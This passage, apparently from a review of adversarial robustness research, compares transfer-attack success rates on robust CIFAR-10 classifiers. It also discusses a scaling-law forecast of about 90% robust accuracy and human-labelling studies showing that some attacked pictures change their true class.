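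That 8.94% is slightly higher than Square Attack's 8.65%, although MI-FGSM sends the target only one picture and Square Attack sends up to 1,000. For an attacker who pays for each query, a robust surrogate, which RobustBench provides for free, could be far more useful than a larger query budget. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance whether the target is robust, since testing one picture from an ordinary surrogate and one from a robust surrogate takes only two queries.

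Huang and Zhang had already combined robust surrogates with queries in 2019. Their attack, TREMBA, used a generator trained against a defended ResNet-152 to attack a defended ResNeXt-101 from the same earlier paper. The perturbation budget was just under 8/255, with up to 50,000 queries per image. TREMBA succeeded on 49.59% of images, compared with 29.72% for a similar search without a generator. Starting that search from the surrogate's adversarial examples raised its success rate by only three or four percentage points, so most of TREMBA's advantage came from searching the generator's compressed space. In RobustBlack, TREMBA with robust surrogates succeeded on at most 10.58% of images against the defended targets, but with half the perturbation budget and less than a tenth of the queries.

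Djilani and colleagues compared undefended surrogates with strongly defended ones. They did not test surrogates with mild adversarial training, which other researchers have studied as a way to improve transfer. Attacks built on a mildly robust surrogate might work reasonably well against both ordinary and robust targets.

### The ensemble with an ordinary member

MixedNUTS has the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine models, but BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded on it almost four times as often as on Swin-L. DI-FGSM succeeded on 2.65% of pictures against MixedNUTS and 0.85% against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues attribute these higher rates to the ordinary network inside MixedNUTS, which perturbations from ordinary surrogates can fool. On some pictures, this is enough to change the combined answer.

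With robust surrogates, eight of the 11 attacks succeeded less often on MixedNUTS than on Swin-L, which supports this explanation. MI-FGSM, for example, succeeded 7.59% of the time on MixedNUTS and 8.94% on Swin-L. LGV was one of the three exceptions, with 4.90% on MixedNUTS and 1.57% on Swin-L, as expected because its surrogate had lost its robustness.

The ordinary member seems to do MixedNUTS little harm in practice. BASES succeeded on 4.77% of images with ordinary surrogates but on 11.77% with robust ones, so a well-prepared attacker would choose robust surrogates against MixedNUTS as well.

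## How far robustness on CIFAR-10 can rise

The leading CIFAR-10 model still gets 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger networks and more training pictures could remove these errors. They estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change what the picture shows.

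### Scaling laws for robustness

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers had used such formulas for language models. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training and added the quality of the generated pictures:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

L is the TRADES loss on the test set, which covers both clean and attacked pictures. N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far the statistics of the generated pictures are from those of real ones, and is zero when they match. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third remains no matter how large both become.

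The largest network in the fit had 316 million weights. With 100 million of the best generated pictures (FID 1.65), the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, or 0.73 in total. A straight line fitted to the same kind of runs converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

This gives 71%. It is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which tends to be about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

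To fit the main constants, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images from the best generator. They excluded runs that gave small networks a lot of good data, because those networks were too small to make use of it. Their stated rule removes 12 of the 40 runs, and putting them back hardly changed the constants. They then fitted the two FID exponents to runs on three other sets of images.

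They left two other sets out of the fit, and the formula predicted the losses on both well. One had almost the same quality as the best set, and the other had an FID of 14.26, worse than any set in the fit. This tests the formula on worse pictures, but the forecast depends on better pictures and much larger networks.

Training new networks at the recommended sizes was a harder test. Wang and colleagues' network, the previous leader among plain WideResNets, was too large for the computation spent on it. A network with less than a third as many weights (79 million) scored 71.59% under AutoAttack with the same training computation, 0.9 points more. The current leader has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different pictures, which is outside the range of the main fit. The formula predicts that it would score about 72.6% under AutoAttack, about a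 point below its actual score. The real CIFAR-10 pictures mixed into its training data may explain the difference.

### The forecast of 90%

With perfect images and no limit on data or network size, only the 0.48 remains, which corresponds to 89.8% on the line. With images as good as the best set in the study, the limit is about 84%, so about six points of the forecast depend on better image generators.

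Getting close to the limit would take a very large amount of computation. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of images, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 floating-point operations, even with unlimited perfect pictures. They calculate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips, the leading data-centre processors of the time. A million such chips would need 75 years. Training the current leader took a little over 10^21 operations, several hundred million times fewer. By the study's formulas, the best use of 10^30 operations would be to train a network with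 a few trillion weights on tens of trillions of pictures.

The cost estimate makes a strong case against relying on scale alone, but the 90% itself is less certain. The study used three formulas, and the table converts their predicted losses to accuracy with the same straight line:

| Formula | 10^25 operations, FID 1.76 | Unlimited scale, FID 1.76 | Unlimited scale, perfect pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
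| Simple power law | 88% | not modelled | not modelled |
| Main formula | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| Formula in which poor pictures stop helping sooner | 79% | 85% | 87% |

The forecast is also weak because it relies on a straight line. The line would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, so it must bend somewhere. The forecast assumes it stays straight up to 90%, but the fitted runs reached only a little over 70%. All the runs used WideResNets and one training method, so a better method could have a different limit.

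### What people see in the attacked pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better than their best model. They took all 2,629 images that the model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled each attacked version with one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled only the attacked versions.

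The three people classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

The attack caused only some of the human errors. The model mislabels 632 of the 2,629 pictures without any attack, and people found some of the originals hard too. Average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. Accuracy on the originals was therefore 85% if the 25% is a relative drop, or 89% if it is a difference in percentage points. This means people made roughly 300 to 400 errors on the originals and 950 on the attacked versions, so the attack added about 600 errors, or 6% of the test set.

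The study also counted "invalid" pictures, which no longer fit their original label. A picture was valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues often put the share of invalid pictures at about 10%, but that figure is the average human error rate.

In 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog to pictures of something else. The remaining invalid pictures showed no clear object.

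Three people are too few for a precise estimate, and these three were colleagues who knew that the pictures had been attacked. The web page showed them their scores as they worked, so they may have learned to discount some of the changes. The assumption that they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures also makes human accuracy look higher. But the count of invalid pictures could be too high. One confident correct answer was enough to make a picture valid, so fewer pictures would be invalid under the same rule with 30 labellers. A better rule would use the share of people who recognise the original class. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the pictures in an online quiz to collect more answers, but no larger version of the study seems to have appeared.

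They take the match between the human figure and the forecast as support for both, but this support is weaker than it looks because the human figure depends on which network AutoAttack was attacking. Two similar totals also don't mean that people and networks judge pictures in the same way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the models' answers. The four models used to generate the pictures agreed with people about half the time on average, which was unavoidable because exactly one model in each pair matches whatever a person chooses. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models, which agreed with people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%.

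### Invalid pictures and attack success

AutoAttack succeeds on 1,997 pictures against the leading model, a success rate of 21.3%. If all 727 invalid pictures were among them, 1,270 real adversarial examples would remain, and the rate would fall to 13.6%. So most of the known successes are real mistakes by the model, but up to 36% may not be. Removing the invalid pictures from the test set raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

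The problem should be much smaller for attacks on ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that changes designed to fool an ordinary ImageNet network hardly affected how people classified the pictures, while changes designed on some adversarially trained networks affected it strongly. So even when an attack fools an ordinary network on nearly every picture, almost all of its successes can be real adversarial examples. But if an attack fools a very robust network on a few more pictures than AutoAttack does, it may have done so by making a horse, for example, look like a dog to people.

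A defender shouldn't aim for 100% either, because the model would have to keep answering "horse" for that picture. Such models are possible, so benchmark scores can exceed the human figure. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that changes within an attack budget can also alter the label people give to an MNIST digit. They changed each digit towards a similar picture of another digit and showed the results to 40 people. At the usual L∞ budget of 0.3, people settled on a new label for 21% of the pictures. At 0.4 the share was 37%, and it rose to 88% when one of the researchers edited the digits by hand.

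They then tested a network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. Its labels matched people's on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was correct, but the budget was large enough to turn one digit into another, and the network had learned to ignore the change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the same failure by looking at large changes that don't alter the model's label. It leaves open whether robustness to small changes helps against these.

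Adversarial training may encourage this failure on CIFAR-10 too. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example in which the ten-step attack used in training makes a horse look partly like a dog, but training still rewards the network for classifying the picture as a horse. They suggest removing such pictures from training as well as from the benchmark.

### Other datasets

Nobody seems to have counted invalid pictures at RobustBench's ImageNet budget, which lets each value in a picture change by up to 4/255. For a 224-by-224 photograph, the largest such change has an L2 norm of about 6. Gaziv and colleagues used an L2 budget of 30, at which about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. The share of invalid pictures at RobustBench's budget could be far lower than on CIFAR-10, or about the same.

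The only evidence for CIFAR-100 is an anecdote. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two pictures that an attack had changed by at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience mistook the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the defended model had. Two pictures, presumably chosen because they worked well, aren't enough to tell how common this is.

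A picture can be visibly changed and still be valid. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people correctly identified over 80% of pictures altered by 8/255 as altered, but they could have noticed the noise and still recognised the object.

The effect also appears in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to make such models call a football a cube. Noise fooled an ordinary model, but the attack that fooled a strongly robust one changed the ball's shape until it looked like a cube.

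### Later work on the limit

Work since 2024 supports the view that robustness needs a great deal of data, but hasn't directly tested the 90% figure. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks with guaranteed robustness to small L2 changes on subsets of CIFAR-10. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. Extra computation without extra data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

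Their explanation is that ordinary networks can use patterns too faint for a robust network to rely on. They divided the variation in CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 independent directions, ordered from strongest to weakest. The weakest 1,024 contain only 0.02% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only these still reached about 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker can overwrite such faint patterns with a very small change, so a robust network has to learn from stronger ones, which seem to take more examples to learn.

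Gains of five points per doubling of the training data can't continue for long. Prach and Lampert found that progress slows as accuracy gets high, and the formula from Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of only about 1.2 points from increasing the data from 100 million to 200 million images. The two studies measure different kinds of robustness, but both imply that adding data helps less and less.

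Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 ImageNet models on visible changes such as geometric patterns laid over the picture. Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with a rate 13.4 points lower. The researchers repeated the 90% forecast for CIFAR-10 but didn't test it. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest patterns, so we can't infer much about other kinds of attack from a limit near 90% for small colour changes.

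In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate a much lower theoretical limit of 67.49% for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some pictures could reasonably belong to more than one class, so even an ideal classifier makes some errors. Requiring the same answer for all nearby pictures increases the overlap between classes, and Zhang and Sun calculate the limit from an estimate of this overlap.

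This limit probably applies to a budget smaller than 8/255, because the paper compares it with an existing result of 62.84%, far above the usual certified accuracies at 8/255. A larger budget would lower the limit further, which is hard to reconcile with the human study, where people still recognised most of the pictures that had fooled the best model at 8/255. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the attack wasn't aimed at people, but the theoretical estimate may well overstate how much the classes overlap.
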